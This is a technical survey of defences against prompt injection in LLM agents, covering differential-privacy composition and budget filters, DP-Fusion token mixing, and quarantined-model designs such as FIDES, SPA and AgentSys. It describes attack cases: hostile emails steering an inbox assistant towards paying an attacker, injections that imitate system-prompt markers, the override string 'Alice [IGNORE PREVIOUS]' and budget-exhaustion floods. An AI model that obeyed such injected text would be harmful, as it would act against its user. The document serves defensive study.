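The composition rules apply even when the designer does not fix every context before the run, and they would be of little use for agents otherwise. Dwork and colleagues proved them for an experiment in which an adversary chooses the inputs round by round. A hidden bit, 0 or 1, stays the same throughout. In each round, the adversary chooses two neighbouring inputs and a mechanism that meets the per-round budget, then sees the mechanism's output on the input selected by the hidden bit before choosing the next pair. The theorems bound how much the adversary's complete record of outputs can differ between the two values of the bit.

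To give an intuition, Dwork and colleagues imagine that one input always contains Bob's data and the other contains junk instead. An attacker's email can stand in for Bob's data, and a placeholder for the junk. The two values of the hidden bit then correspond to the attacked run and the baseline run.

The theorems apply to wiring B because they compare the two runs given the same earlier replies. When the agent actually runs, the two runs soon produce different replies, so by the fiftieth call their contexts may differ in much more than the email. But given any particular 49 replies, the fiftieth context contains those replies and either the email or the placeholder, so the two versions are neighbours. The earlier calls' budgets already include the attacker's effect on how likely those 49 replies were.

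The adversary in the experiment is stronger than a real injector. It chooses both inputs in full, including the parts that would come from the user, and reads every output. An injector writes only some of the text and may see only an occasional reply, so the theorems also cover attackers who write new text in response to the replies they see. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) adds that the definition protects against adversaries with any outside knowledge, so the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the assistant's instructions and the user's habits.

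The adversary in the experiment only tries to guess the hidden bit, but the theorems bound the probability of every set of records, including the set of all records in which the assistant pays the attacker.

Real agents can still break the experiment's conditions. Hidden reasoning that one call passes to the next has to count as output, as saved files do. The program also has to label all of the attacker's text. If it treats an attacker's calendar invitation as trusted, the invitation remains in the baseline run, and the payment's baseline probability may no longer be one in a million.

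The calls also need fresh randomness. *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters* (Haney, Shoemate and colleagues, 2023) points this out for adaptive composition generally. A program that reuses one random seed can recreate the earlier XOR example. Each reply seems to have $\varepsilon=0$ when tested with a fresh seed, but two replies together reveal a fact about the email.

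### Post-processing

Differential privacy has its own version of the cascade rule, called *post-processing*. Any computation on a call's output keeps the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, provided it does not read the original text again. When $\delta=0$, the proof is an average over the call's possible replies. If $f$ is the later computation, then

$$\Pr[f(Y)\in S\mid u]=\sum_y\Pr[y\mid u]\Pr[f(y)\in S]\le e^\varepsilon\Pr[f(Y)\in S\mid u_0].$$

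In wiring A, the 99 later calls and all their tool use make up one such computation, so the total stays at 0.1.

The program therefore doesn't need to label the model's replies as untrusted. In wiring B, the fiftieth call reads the email and 49 earlier replies, and the email may have influenced all of those replies. For this call, the designer counts one exposure for the email and none for the replies, whereas taint tracking would mark all 49 replies as untrusted. The replies can go uncounted only if the designer counts every exposure of the original text.

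### Runs without a fixed length

The theorems so far require the designer to fix the number of exposures and each call's budget before the run. An agent normally runs until the model returns a final answer, and the email may affect when that happens. Rogers and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a program that keeps querying a database until an answer passes a threshold. No useful fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describe the program, because it might run arbitrarily long.

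A hard cap on the number of calls solves this, but the privacy bound must then cover the maximum, even if most runs need far fewer. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026) caps the number of calls that read private data and counts every retry and empty output towards the cap. For the analysis, it pads shorter runs with fixed symbols up to the maximum, so basic composition applies. One example schedules four prompts with up to eight attempts each, at $\varepsilon=0.025$ and $\delta=2\times10^{-8}$ per attempt. The 32 attempts add up to $\varepsilon=0.8$ and $\delta=6.4\times10^{-7}$.

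A *privacy filter* is more flexible because it lets the agent choose each call's budget using earlier replies. The designer sets a total budget before the run. Before each call, the filter checks whether the budgets used so far, plus the next one, would exceed that total, and stops further access if they would. The whole run still satisfies the total.

The simplest filter adds up the epsilons and deltas. Rogers and colleagues proved that this works, but also that the advanced formula does not always give a valid bound when applied to the budgets actually used. Their own filter recovers the square-root growth, with larger constants. To allow 100 exposures with an epsilon of 0.1 each and a delta of one in a million, it needs a preset total epsilon of about 8.7, which would let the probability of the payment reach about 0.6%.

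Whitehouse and colleagues removed almost all of this cost. When the individual calls have no delta, their filter stops the run before

$$\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2}+\tfrac12\sum_i\varepsilon_i^2$$

exceeds the preset total. A total of 5.76 is enough for the same 100 exposures. Since the formula adds squares, one call at 0.5 uses as much of the total as 25 calls at 0.1. A call that has to copy an eight-digit account number from an invoice needs an epsilon of at least 18.3, so this filter would refuse it even at the start of the run.

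Every filter relies on correct budgets for the individual calls. Haney and colleagues note that the program must be able to verify these budgets, for example by running only mechanisms with proven bounds. An ordinary call to a language model has no such bound. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, still lists accounting over a whole session as an open problem.

### Running totals

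A *privacy odometer* reports how much the run has used so far instead of enforcing a total. For example, a person could check the reading before approving a payment and reject the request if the attacker's texts might already have had a large influence. Rogers and colleagues require all the readings in a run to be valid at once, except with a small probability $\delta$.

This makes an odometer harder to build than a filter. In the coin example, an attacker who watches the replies could wait for an unusual streak of heads and stop there. A streak is more likely to occur somewhere in a long run than to end at a call chosen in advance. Rogers and colleagues used such an attacker to prove that no odometer can always match advanced composition. The unavoidable loss is small, though. Whitehouse and colleagues built odometers that match advanced composition at one chosen moment, and others that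 stay within a very slowly growing factor of it at every moment. Lécuyer's odometer tracks a series of increasingly large filters and returns the size of the smallest one that would have allowed the run.

An odometer reading that is valid for the full record of replies may not be valid for a summary of them. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) proves that a guarantee whose size depends on the output, and which holds except with probability $\delta$, can fail after the output is processed, even if the processing doesn't use the original data. Versions with $\delta=0$ or based on Rényi divergence do not have this problem, and neither do filters, which give an ordinary guarantee for the whole run.

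*An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026) distinguishes odometers that use a run's actual losses from those that use only the mechanisms. An agent's program can calculate the actual loss if it can access the model's probabilities. It computes each reply's probability with the email in the context and again with the placeholder, then adds the logarithm of their ratio to a running total. Unlike Clarkson and Schneider's monitor, this comparison with the baseline doesn't require the probability of each attacker text.

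Suppose the program blocks every action once this total exceeds $\ln10$. Any sequence of replies that still leads to a payment is at most ten times as likely as in the baseline run, so the payment has a probability of at most ten in a million. This works without a bound on each call, but it requires evaluating the model a second time for every reply and, like any tight ratio bound, would block genuine invoices.

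### Interleaved sessions

An assistant may sort the inbox in one session while it plans a trip in another, and both sessions may read the attacker's email. The attacker could then use a reply from one session to write the next message to the other. If the designer has a bound for each call under every possible history, the adaptive experiment still covers this case, because the calls form a single sequence ordered by time.

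The harder case is a session that keeps a hidden state between replies and has a guarantee only as a whole. Haney and colleagues proved that every valid filter or odometer for mechanisms that answer once also works for such sessions when they are interleaved. Their result covers guarantees stated in $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as well as those stated in Rényi divergence at a fixed order. If two sessions each have a total $\varepsilon$ of 1, their combined total is therefore at most 2, however the attacker switches between them.

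Interleaving the sessions doesn't weaken the bound, but counting their exposures separately does. If each session has its own filter with a total of 5.76, basic composition gives a combined total of 11.52, which allows the probability of the payment to reach about 10%. Counting all 200 exposures together gives 8.4 and a limit of about 0.5%. A single filter shared by both sessions would keep the total at 5.76 and stop them after 100 exposures combined.

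### Exhausting the budget

A filter gives an attacker a new way to disrupt the assistant. If the filter allows 100 exposures in total, an attacker can send 100 emails and exhaust it before the assistant reaches the user's genuine mail. The payment is still unlikely, but the assistant can no longer do its job. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it limits only the effect of what the emails contain, and 100 dull placeholders would exhaust the filter in the baseline run too.

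The attack is easier if the amount deducted from the budget depends on the text. Thareja and colleagues mention an earlier system, SUBMIX, that can run out of budget early because its accounting depends on the data. An attacker could use up such a system's budget faster by writing one email that changes the model's predictions as much as possible. The running total of actual losses has the same weakness.

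When the budget runs out, the program can still make calls that read only trusted text and earlier replies, because these use none of it. Lécuyer's filter skips a call that would exceed the total and returns an empty result, then allows later calls that fit. *Private-RAG* (2025) describes filters for individual data points, which exclude a point once its own budget is used up and keep using the rest. *PlanTwin* (2026) similarly gives each object a different kind of budget that limits how many of its details an agent reveals to a cloud model. In a session of 58 tasks, several objects used up their budgets, and the system withheld them while the agent carried on.

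An inbox assistant could likewise give each sender a separate budget, so a flood of emails from one address would not block other senders. But an attacker can open many addresses, and group privacy adds their budgets together. If each sender has a total epsilon of 1, an attacker with 14 addresses has a total of 14, enough to make the one-in-a-million payment certain.

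## Bounding influence by mixing output distributions token by token

The composition rules require a proven bound for each call, and an ordinary call to a language model has none. DP-Fusion (Thareja et al.) provides one by changing how the program picks each token of the reply. At every step, the program computes the model's next-token probabilities without the untrusted text, then lets that text change them only by a limited amount.

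### How DP-Fusion chooses a token

A language model normally gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws the next token at random from those probabilities. DP-Fusion changes the probabilities before the draw. For a single block of untrusted text, it works like this:

1. The program labels the untrusted tokens and makes a second copy of the context with placeholder characters in their place.
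2. The model reads both copies, each followed by the reply so far. This gives two distributions for the next token, $p_1$ with the untrusted text and $p_0$ without it.
3. The program forms the mixture $\lambda p_1+(1-\lambda)p_0$. It looks for the largest weight $\lambda$, from 0 to 1, that keeps the order-2 Rényi divergence between the mixture and $p_0$ within a cap $c$ in both directions.
4. The program draws a token from the mixture, adds it to the reply in both copies, and returns to step 2.

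Thareja and colleagues prove that the divergence from $p_0$ never falls as $\lambda$ grows, so the program can find the weight by bisection. It tries the midpoint of the range, keeps the upper half if the divergence there is within the cap and the lower half if not, and stops when the range is no wider than 0.0001, which takes 14 halvings. The program then uses the lower end of the range, so that rounding doesn't push the divergence over the cap.

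Suppose the next token is "yes" with probability 90% if the model sees an email and 10% if it doesn't. With a cap of 0.002, the largest allowed weight is about 1.7%, and the probability of "yes" rises from 10% to 11.3%. With a cap of 1, the largest allowed weight is about 49%, and the probability of "yes" rises to about 49%.

With one block of untrusted text, the model runs two forward passes per token instead of one. With $m$ blocks that have separate caps, it runs $m+1$ passes, one without any block and one with each block alone. The program mixes each block's distribution with $p_0$ and averages the $m$ results. The passes can run in parallel, so the delay is about the same as for one pass, but computation and memory grow with $m$.

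DP-Fusion adapts a method from *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (Flemings, Razaviyayn and Annavaram, 2024). Like that method, it requires the program to sample from the whole mixture. Many applications instead always take the most likely token or sample only from a few likely ones. A tiny shift in probability can then change a token from impossible to certain, which breaks the guarantee. The program also needs the model's full next-token probabilities. Many open-weight models provide these, as *InvisibleInk* (2025) points out, but a service that returns only text does not.

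### Each token is an exposure

The attacker's text is in the context for every token of the reply, so one call is already a composition. Write $P$ for the distribution of the whole reply with the attacker's text and $Q$ for the baseline. Both are products with one factor per token. Given any earlier tokens, the cap means that the average squared ratio for the next token is at most $e^c$. Averaging over the last token first, then the one before it, and so on gives, for a reply of $T$ tokens,

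$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right)^2\right]\le e^{Tc}.$$

The order-2 divergence for the call is therefore at most $Tc$. At a cap of 0.002, a 100-token reply has a budget of 0.2. In wiring B of the inbox example, 100 such calls amount to 10,000 token-level exposures. The designer has to set $T$ to the length of the longest reply the program permits, just as they have to count the largest number of calls it permits.

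### What the cap allows for a rare event

Let $D$ be the total order-2 divergence, and let $E$ be a harmful event such as the payment to the attacker. The first step is to express $D$ as a *chi-square divergence*, which adds up squared differences between two distributions:

$$\sum_y\frac{(P(y)-Q(y))^2}{Q(y)}=\sum_y\frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)}-1=e^D-1.$$

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) uses the general form of this identity to study poisoned training data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much the probability of $E$ can rise:

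$$P(E)-Q(E)=\sum_{y\in E}\sqrt{Q(y)}\cdot\frac{P(y)-Q(y)}{\sqrt{Q(y)}}\le\sqrt{Q(E)}\,\sqrt{e^D-1}.$$

Therefore

$$P(E)\le Q(E)+\sqrt{Q(E)\,(e^D-1)}.$$

The table applies this to the payment, with a one-in-a-million baseline, one labelled block, a cap of 0.002 per token and 100 tokens per call.

| Calls that read the email | Total divergence | Highest probability of payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (wiring A) | 0.2 | 0.047% |
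| 10 | 2 | 0.25% |
| 30 | 6 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 10 | 15% |
| 69 | 13.8 | 99% |
| 70 or more | 14 or more | No limit |

Wiring B loses all protection at the 70th call. Even in wiring A, the payment can become about 470 times more likely, because the square root turns a small divergence into a large ratio for a rare event. Keeping the payment's probability below two in a million after one call would require a cap of about $10^{-8}$ per token.

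Much of this weakness comes from capping the divergence at only one order. Limiting the probability ratio caps it at every order. If no token's probability could rise or fall by more than a factor of $e^{0.045}$, the order-2 cap of 0.002 would hold automatically, and the designer could use whichever order gives the tightest bound on the payment's probability. That bound would be about 9.5 in a million for one call and about 0.06% for ten.

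### Checking the cap against the theorem

Thareja and colleagues' own theorem charges more for the same cap. They write the cap as $\alpha\beta$, with the order $\alpha$ set to 2. For one block and $T$ tokens, their theorem gives

$$\varepsilon=4\beta T+\ln(1/\delta).$$

The charge per token is $4\beta$, which is twice the cap. The doubling is safe but unnecessary with one block, because every token of the baseline run then comes from $p_0$ and the cap directly limits the divergence from $p_0$. Under Flemings and colleagues' theorem, which Thareja and colleagues cite for the proof, the charge in this case is just the cap. A designer who prefers the higher charge can get the figures in the table by setting the cap to 0.001, the smallest value Thareja and colleagues tested.

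With several blocks, the two papers' formulas differ in the other direction. Flemings and colleagues' formula has $4\alpha\beta$ in an exponent where Thareja and colleagues' has $4\beta$, so at order 2 Thareja and colleagues' printed exponent is half as large. The larger exponent is the safer choice for a designer who gives each document a separate cap.

The theorem's conversion to epsilon and delta is also poorly suited to rare harms. Thareja and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.001, which is a thousand times the payment's baseline probability. The term $\ln(1/\delta)$ adds 6.9 to epsilon, which multiplies the baseline by about a thousand. Together, these two terms put the limit on the payment's probability at 0.2% before the model has written a token.

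### Tests on personal data

Most of Thareja and colleagues' experiments test how well DP-Fusion hides personal details. They had Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, paraphrase 100 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators had marked names, dates, case numbers and five other kinds of personal detail. The paraphrases had up to 900 tokens, and the caps ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. The attacker knew the model, the method and the rest of the document, and had to pick the hidden details from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

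At both the tightest and loosest caps, DP-Fusion behaves much like redaction. One attack succeeded 62.7% of the time when the model paraphrased the full document and 27.7% when it paraphrased a redacted copy. Against DP-Fusion, it succeeded 26.0% of the time at the tightest cap and 29.3% at the loosest. *Perplexity*, the measure of quality, is lower when the model assigns the original text a higher probability. It was 1.03 with the full document, 1.46 with the redacted copy, and between 1.43 and 1.46 with DP-Fusion. GPT-4o-mini judged that DP-Fusion's paraphrase kept more information than the redacted copy's 45% of the time at the tightest cap and 56% at the loosest.

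### The test for prompt injection

The evidence on prompt injection comes from a single experiment in an appendix. Thareja and colleagues took 100 questions with supporting passages and tried ten injections on each, for 1,000 attacks. Each attack inserted one injection into one passage. The injection imitated the markers that open a system prompt and contained an instruction to begin the answer with a phrase such as "I AM GOD" or "HELLO 3000". An attack succeeded if the model repeated the phrase exactly.

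Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 51.2% of the time on average, with rates for the ten phrases ranging from 3% to 90%. The main text gives the undefended rate as at least 90%, but only one phrase reached that. With DP-Fusion, no attack succeeded at caps of 0.001, 0.01 or 1, which Thareja and colleagues call "perfect security". The success rate was 0.2% at a cap of 5, 12.8% at 10, and 51.9% at 100.

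The experiment provides little evidence about agents, because the model had no tools and made one call per question. An attacker had no payment to trigger and no later steps to influence. Even for this one attack, zero successes in 1,000 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. A cap of 1 also provides almost no formal protection, because by the 14th token the bound no longer limits the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

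Exact repetition is also an easy attack for DP-Fusion to stop. The model would almost never write "HELLO 3000" in answer to an ordinary question, so $p_0$ gives the phrase a tiny probability and the cap keeps the weight on the injected version small. An attacker who only wants a slightly more favourable summary, or the second of two plausible contacts, needs a much smaller change in the output probabilities.

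The program in the test was also told which passage was poisoned, and it removed only that one to calculate $p_0$. A deployed assistant wouldn't have that information. If it puts all the passages in one block, $p_0$ comes from the model answering the question without any of them. If it gives each of ten passages its own block, averaging limits the passage with the answer to a tenth of the weight, and the model can't combine facts from different passages because no copy of the context contains two. Thareja and colleagues didn't report how many questions the model still answered correctly in this experiment.

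### When the labels miss attacker text

If the program fails to label part of the attacker's text, that part appears in both copies of the context. The model may then follow the injection even when it calculates $p_0$, and the cap keeps the reply close to a baseline that the attacker controls. If the unlabelled part alone leads to a payment 90% of the time, $Q(E)$ is 0.9 instead of one in a million, and the bound is useless. DP-Fusion can even help the attacker, because it weakens the effect of any labelled text that would have made the payment less likely.

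In the experiments on personal data, imperfect labels weakened the method. Automatic taggers missed between 3.9% and 19.4% of the names in the court judgments. When the best tagger replaced the human annotators, the average success rate of attacks on DP-Fusion rose from 27% to 38% at a cap of 0.01. The same change raised the success rate of attacks on redaction more, from 28% to 51%.

Labelling untrusted text should be easier than finding personal details, because the label depends on where the text came from, not what it means. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) points out that an application already knows whether each passage came from the system prompt, the user, the model or an outside document. But whoever supplies a passage may not have written it, as when a user pastes a stranger's email into a request. Labelling too much text as untrusted is safer than labelling too little, since it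 only reduces how much the model can use.

### How little of a document gets through

The cap applies equally to an injected command and to the information the user wants. With a total divergence of 0.2 for the call, the formula implies that the model can correctly return the eight-digit account number from an invoice at most once in about 21,000 attempts. As with a ratio bound, any budget large enough for the model to copy the number reliably is too large to limit the payment.

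The budget also hurts short answers because it applies to each token. If the model has a 50% chance of guessing a yes-or-no fact without the document, a cap of 0.002 lets the document raise the probability of a correct one-token answer to only about 52%.

Thareja and colleagues measured this drawback with four-option multiple-choice questions about short extracts from the court judgments. The model answered each question from a paraphrase of the extract. The table shows those results alongside the injection results and the formal bound for one labelled block. The two experiments used different texts and tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

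| Cap per token | Correct answers about the document | Successful injections | Token at which the bound for a one-in-a-million event becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36% | 0% | 13,816th |
| 0.01 | 37% | 0% | 1,382nd |
| 0.1 | 38% | Not tested | 139th |
| 1 | Not tested | 0% | 14th |
| 5 | 60% | 0.2% | 3rd |
| 10 | 85% | 12.8% | 2nd |

The model answered 98% of the questions correctly from a paraphrase of the full extract and 34% from a paraphrase of a redacted copy. At caps of 0.1 or less, DP-Fusion recovered almost none of that difference. It recovered much more at caps of 5 and 10, but at those caps the formal bound no longer guarantees anything after at most three tokens. A cap of 5 may still be useful against crude injections, though only the experiment supports this.

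*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) wastes less of the budget. It mixes a model that may reproduce copyrighted text with one trained only on openly licensed text, and sets one budget for the whole reply. When both models would write the same next token, the mixture uses almost none of the budget, which leaves more for later tokens. In the paper's tests, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in copying between the two models. With one pair of models, it ran only 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone, because the safe model was much smaller.

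Saving unused budget would also work in DP-Fusion with one labelled block, because the baseline reply always comes from $p_0$ and the total stays below its limit on every path. A yes-or-no answer at the end of a 100-token reply could then use most of the 0.2 budget, which could raise its accuracy from 50% to at most about 73%. But the saved budget would also be available for the payment.

The main guarantee in He et al. limits relative entropy, which protects against rare events even less than limiting order-2 divergence does. A total relative entropy of 0.2, in natural-logarithm units, would allow the probability of the one-in-a-million payment to reach about 2.2%, compared with 0.047% for the same amount of order-2 divergence.

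### Other private decoding methods

Earlier methods protected training data, or hid a document's contents with noise that didn't depend on what the model would have written without the document. *Differentially Private Decoding in Large Language Models* (2022) mixes the model's distribution with a uniform one, which makes every token equally likely. This ruins the text long before it gives a strong guarantee. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a mixture that is 90% uniform, changing the context can still make a token about 5,600 times more likely. In Thareja and colleagues' tests, that mixture produced a jumble of words and symbols from several languages. They also tested DP-Prompt, which clips the model's scores before sampling. The setting that produced readable text had an epsilon above 100,000.

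Flemings and colleagues made the noise less destructive by mixing predictions with those of a public language model instead of a uniform distribution. They split a private dataset into 80 parts, trained a copy of GPT-2 on each, and limited how far each copy could move the public model's predictions. With an epsilon of 8 for 1,024 predictions, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 38.6 for the public model to 32.0, compared with 25.1 for a model trained without protection. DP-Fusion applies the same idea to text in the context, replacing the public model's predictions with the model's predictions when that text is removed.

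The 2026 work that applies such bounds to agents deals with secrets leaking from the agent. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) assumes that changing the private data changes each of the model's scores by at most $\Delta$. Each token then has an epsilon of at most $2\Delta$ divided by the sampling temperature, and the epsilons add up over the message. At a temperature of 1, keeping the total epsilon of a 100-token message to 0.1 requires $\Delta$ to be at most 0.0005. A document meant to change the answer will usually change the scores by much more.

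*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests privacy over several turns, in 21,600 sessions where an agent running GPT-5.4 nano answered an adversary's questions about patients. The agent used tools to add noise to the patients' private values before replying, which protects against what the adversary learns but not against how the adversary's text affects the agent. *Profile-DP* (2026) runs DP-Fusion itself on a newer Qwen model, but only to compare it with a method that protects user profiles. None of these three experiments tests whether a bound stops an injected instruction.

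Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keep the privacy loss from growing with every token by releasing only a few keywords. Their program answers the question separately from each retrieved document and counts how many answers contain each word. It releases the most common words if a noisy check finds that they lead the rest by a large enough margin. The model then writes the final reply from only the question and those words. One hostile document can change only one of the answers, so it can change each word's count by at most one. This works when many documents contain the same fact, but it is poorly suited to facts such as the account number on an invoice, which usually appears in only one email.

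## Bounding influence by restricting what a call may return

DP-Fusion limits how far untrusted text can shift the probability of each reply. A designer can instead restrict which replies are possible. If the call that reads the attacker's email can return only "yes" or "no", it passes on at most 1 bit, however long the email is and even if the model obeys every injection in it. The program doesn't need the model's token probabilities to enforce this bound.

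### The dual-model pattern

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes the usual way to build this, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A *privileged model* receives the user's request, plans the work and has access to the tools, but never reads untrusted text. When a task requires reading such text, the privileged model calls a *quarantined model*, which has no tools.

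The quarantined model's result can be returned in two ways. In the first, the privileged model receives only the name of a variable that holds the result. For example, the quarantined model extracts an email address from a document, and the privileged model calls the email tool with that variable as the recipient. An injection in the document can change the address, but it can't make the agent call a different tool.

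In the second, the privileged model sees the result itself, but only if the result has a restricted form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accountants. A quarantined model reads each file and returns only whether it contains an invoice. An attacker can at most get a malicious file included in the email, which they could also have done by writing an invoice.

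### Types that cannot hold an instruction

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned the second way into a general method. The quarantined model may return integers, floating-point numbers, Booleans (true or false), and strings chosen from a list the designer has vetted. None of these can hold a sentence, so they can't carry an injected command. The model may return several such values together, but the method caps the length of arrays because a long enough list of numbers can spell out text.

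They built three agents with and without this restriction and attacked each with one fixed injection.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unrestricted → restricted | Successful attacks, unrestricted → restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90% → 91% | 63% → 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

An agent loses nothing from the restriction when a few values can express what the task needs. The scheduling agent, for example, only needs to know which time slots the other person suggested. The bug-fixing agent loses much more, because it receives a bug category, a difficulty estimate, and a list of suspicious code regions, but not the reporter's description of what went wrong.

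The zeros mean that no injection made the agent follow a new instruction, such as creating an unrelated file. An attacker could still influence the agent with false information. For example, a false bug report could direct the agent to working login code and label it a logic flaw. Jacob and colleagues treat such misinformation as outside their defence's scope. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* calls it judgment manipulation, and no restriction on types prevents it, because a wrong answer can still be of an allowed type.

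The shopping agent has some protection even against this. A quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and, separately, on how relevant it is. The privileged model receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews. One hostile review among many can barely move a median, but an attacker who writes more than half of the reviews can set it.

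### Returns that may contain text

Wen and colleagues' AgentSys drops the strict types so that the agent stays more useful. For every tool call, the main agent declares which fields the call should return, such as a name and an email address. A temporary worker model then reads the raw tool result and returns an object with those fields, and the program discards the worker's context. Because the main agent declares the fields before seeing the result, the attacker cannot influence that choice.

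The fields may be strings, however, so an attacker can write "Alice [IGNORE PREVIOUS]" where a name should be. The program also accepts any return that parses as JSON, a standard text format for structured data, even if it doesn't match the declared fields. Workers can also call tools, but a second model, the validator, has to approve calls with side effects, such as sending or deleting. If it refuses, a sanitizer removes instruction-like text from the tool result and the worker tries again.

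On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time without a defence and 0.8% with AgentSys. AgentSys completed about as many tasks as the undefended agent. Separate contexts provide most of the protection, since the attack success rate was 2.2% with them alone and 8.6% with only the validator and sanitizer. In the same tests, CaMeL, which enforces stricter rules, stopped every attack but completed only 30% of tasks, compared with 64% for AgentSys.

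Wen and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the return value. In one, they told the worker to add a field containing the malicious text. In another, they used a language model to refine the injection over repeated attempts, which raised the overall success rate to 2.1% and the rate on banking tasks to 6.9%. These rates are low, but a string field sets no limit on what a better attack could do.

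### What a yes-or-no answer may trigger

Suppose a user asks an assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. Strict taint tracking blocks this, but FIDES, a planner by Costa and colleagues, can permit it. A quarantined model first answers only whether the emails contain a request. If the answer is yes, a second quarantined call extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

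To support this, FIDES attaches a type to each security label and orders the types by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean to a list of choices to a string. A policy can then let an untrusted Boolean affect consequential actions while blocking an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues justify this by noting that a Boolean limits the untrusted text's influence to one bit. However, one bit is enough to trigger a payment if the program pays when the answer is "yes".

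With its policies on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. But Costa and colleagues left output type enforcement out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so the results don't show whether trusting Booleans is safe.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) makes the opposite choice. Its planner writes a complete plan for each user request before any tool runs, including both branches of every condition and the body of every loop. A checker then follows the trust labels through the plan. A Boolean that a quarantined model extracts from an email stays untrusted, which makes every action in a branch that depends on it untrusted too. If the calendar tool requires trusted input, the checker rejects the meeting plan outright.

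SPA applies the same rule across requests. If the agent retrieves an invoice on Monday and the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday" on Tuesday, Tuesday's planner receives only a description of the stored result. Monday's planner wrote that description before anything had read the invoice. The invoice's contents return only during execution, and they keep their original label.

No injections succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on an extended version with several linked requests. The checks reduced the share of completed tasks from 53% to 29% on AgentDojo and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the extended version. Girrens and Wang attribute most of the loss to legitimate plans that pass untrusted results to actions requiring trusted ones. FIDES uses small types to try to let such plans run.

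### Counting bits over a run

If a call can return $n$ different values, its capacity and its min-capacity are both at most $\log_2 n$ bits.

| Return value | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 |
| A one-hour slot in the scheduling study's week | 63 | 6.0 |
| Two review scores from 0 to 10 | 121 | 6.9 |
| An eight-digit number | 100 million | 26.6 |
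| A 64-bit integer | $1.8\times10^{19}$ | 64 |
| 100 characters from an alphabet of 64 | $64^{100}$ | 600 |

Requiring a call to return an integer is a weak restriction unless the range is also fixed, because an integer can be arbitrarily large. If a designer needs a number between 0 and 10, the program should reject everything else.

Under the sum rule, the bits add up over every call that reads the attacker's text. If all 100 calls of the inbox assistant read the email and each returns one of eight categories, the attacker can have up to 300 bits of influence over the run, which corresponds to about $2\times10^{90}$ possible sequences of answers. In wiring A, the same categories allow at most 3 bits.

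A later step can also reduce the attacker's total influence. Each median in the shopping agent has at most 21 possible values, counting half points, so the two medians together carry at most 8.8 bits per product page, even if the page has a thousand reviews. The number of reviews adds about 10 more bits.

None of these four designs keeps such a total.

| Design | Limit on one return | Total over the run |
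|---|---|---|
| Type-directed privilege separation | Finite if the designer fixes number ranges and array lengths | None |
| FIDES | 1 bit for a Boolean, more for longer lists of choices | None |
| AgentSys | No limit in bits, because strings may return | None |
| SPA | No limit in bits, but the value stays untrusted | None, though trust labels carry over between requests |

FIDES comes closest to tracking a total, because its types stand for amounts of information. But its rule for combining labels takes the larger type instead of adding the amounts. A hundred Booleans combined still count as a Boolean, so a policy that accepts Booleans because each carries 1 bit would also allow an action that depends on 100 bits of attacker text. SPA doesn't need a total for actions that require trusted input, since a single untrusted bit blocks them.

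### Checking every sequence of answers

When the total is small, a designer can test every possible sequence of answers instead of only counting them. Suppose the privileged model sends the quarantined model ten yes-or-no questions about an email, and nothing else about the email reaches the rest of the agent. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sequences of answers. If the rest of the agent is deterministic, each sequence leads to exactly one series of actions. Before opening the email, the program can run the agent with simulated tools once for each sequence, using that sequence in place of the quarantined model's answers, and check the resulting actions.

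If none of the 1,024 runs pays the attacker, no email can cause that payment. The test uses no attack text, and it covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, because whatever the attacker writes, the quarantined model's answers form one of the sequences already tested.

The bit count limits how many outcomes the attacker can choose among, but not what those outcomes are. For example, an agent that sorts an email into one of 1,024 folders has a limit of 10 bits, and so does an agent that makes a payment if it receives one particular 10-bit sequence of answers. The first agent can't lose the user's money, but an attacker who controls the answers can make the second pay every time.

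Checking whole sequences also catches harm that checking each action separately would miss. For example, a run might change a supplier's stored account number and then pay that supplier. Either action may be harmless without the other, but together they send the money to the wrong place.

The check is also less restrictive than SPA's labels. SPA rejects the meeting plan because the decision to create an event depends on an email. The check would accept the plan if both outcomes are harmless. SPA's plans suit the check because a deterministic interpreter executes them and every branch is explicit. A plan with ten conditions and no loops has at most 1,024 paths.

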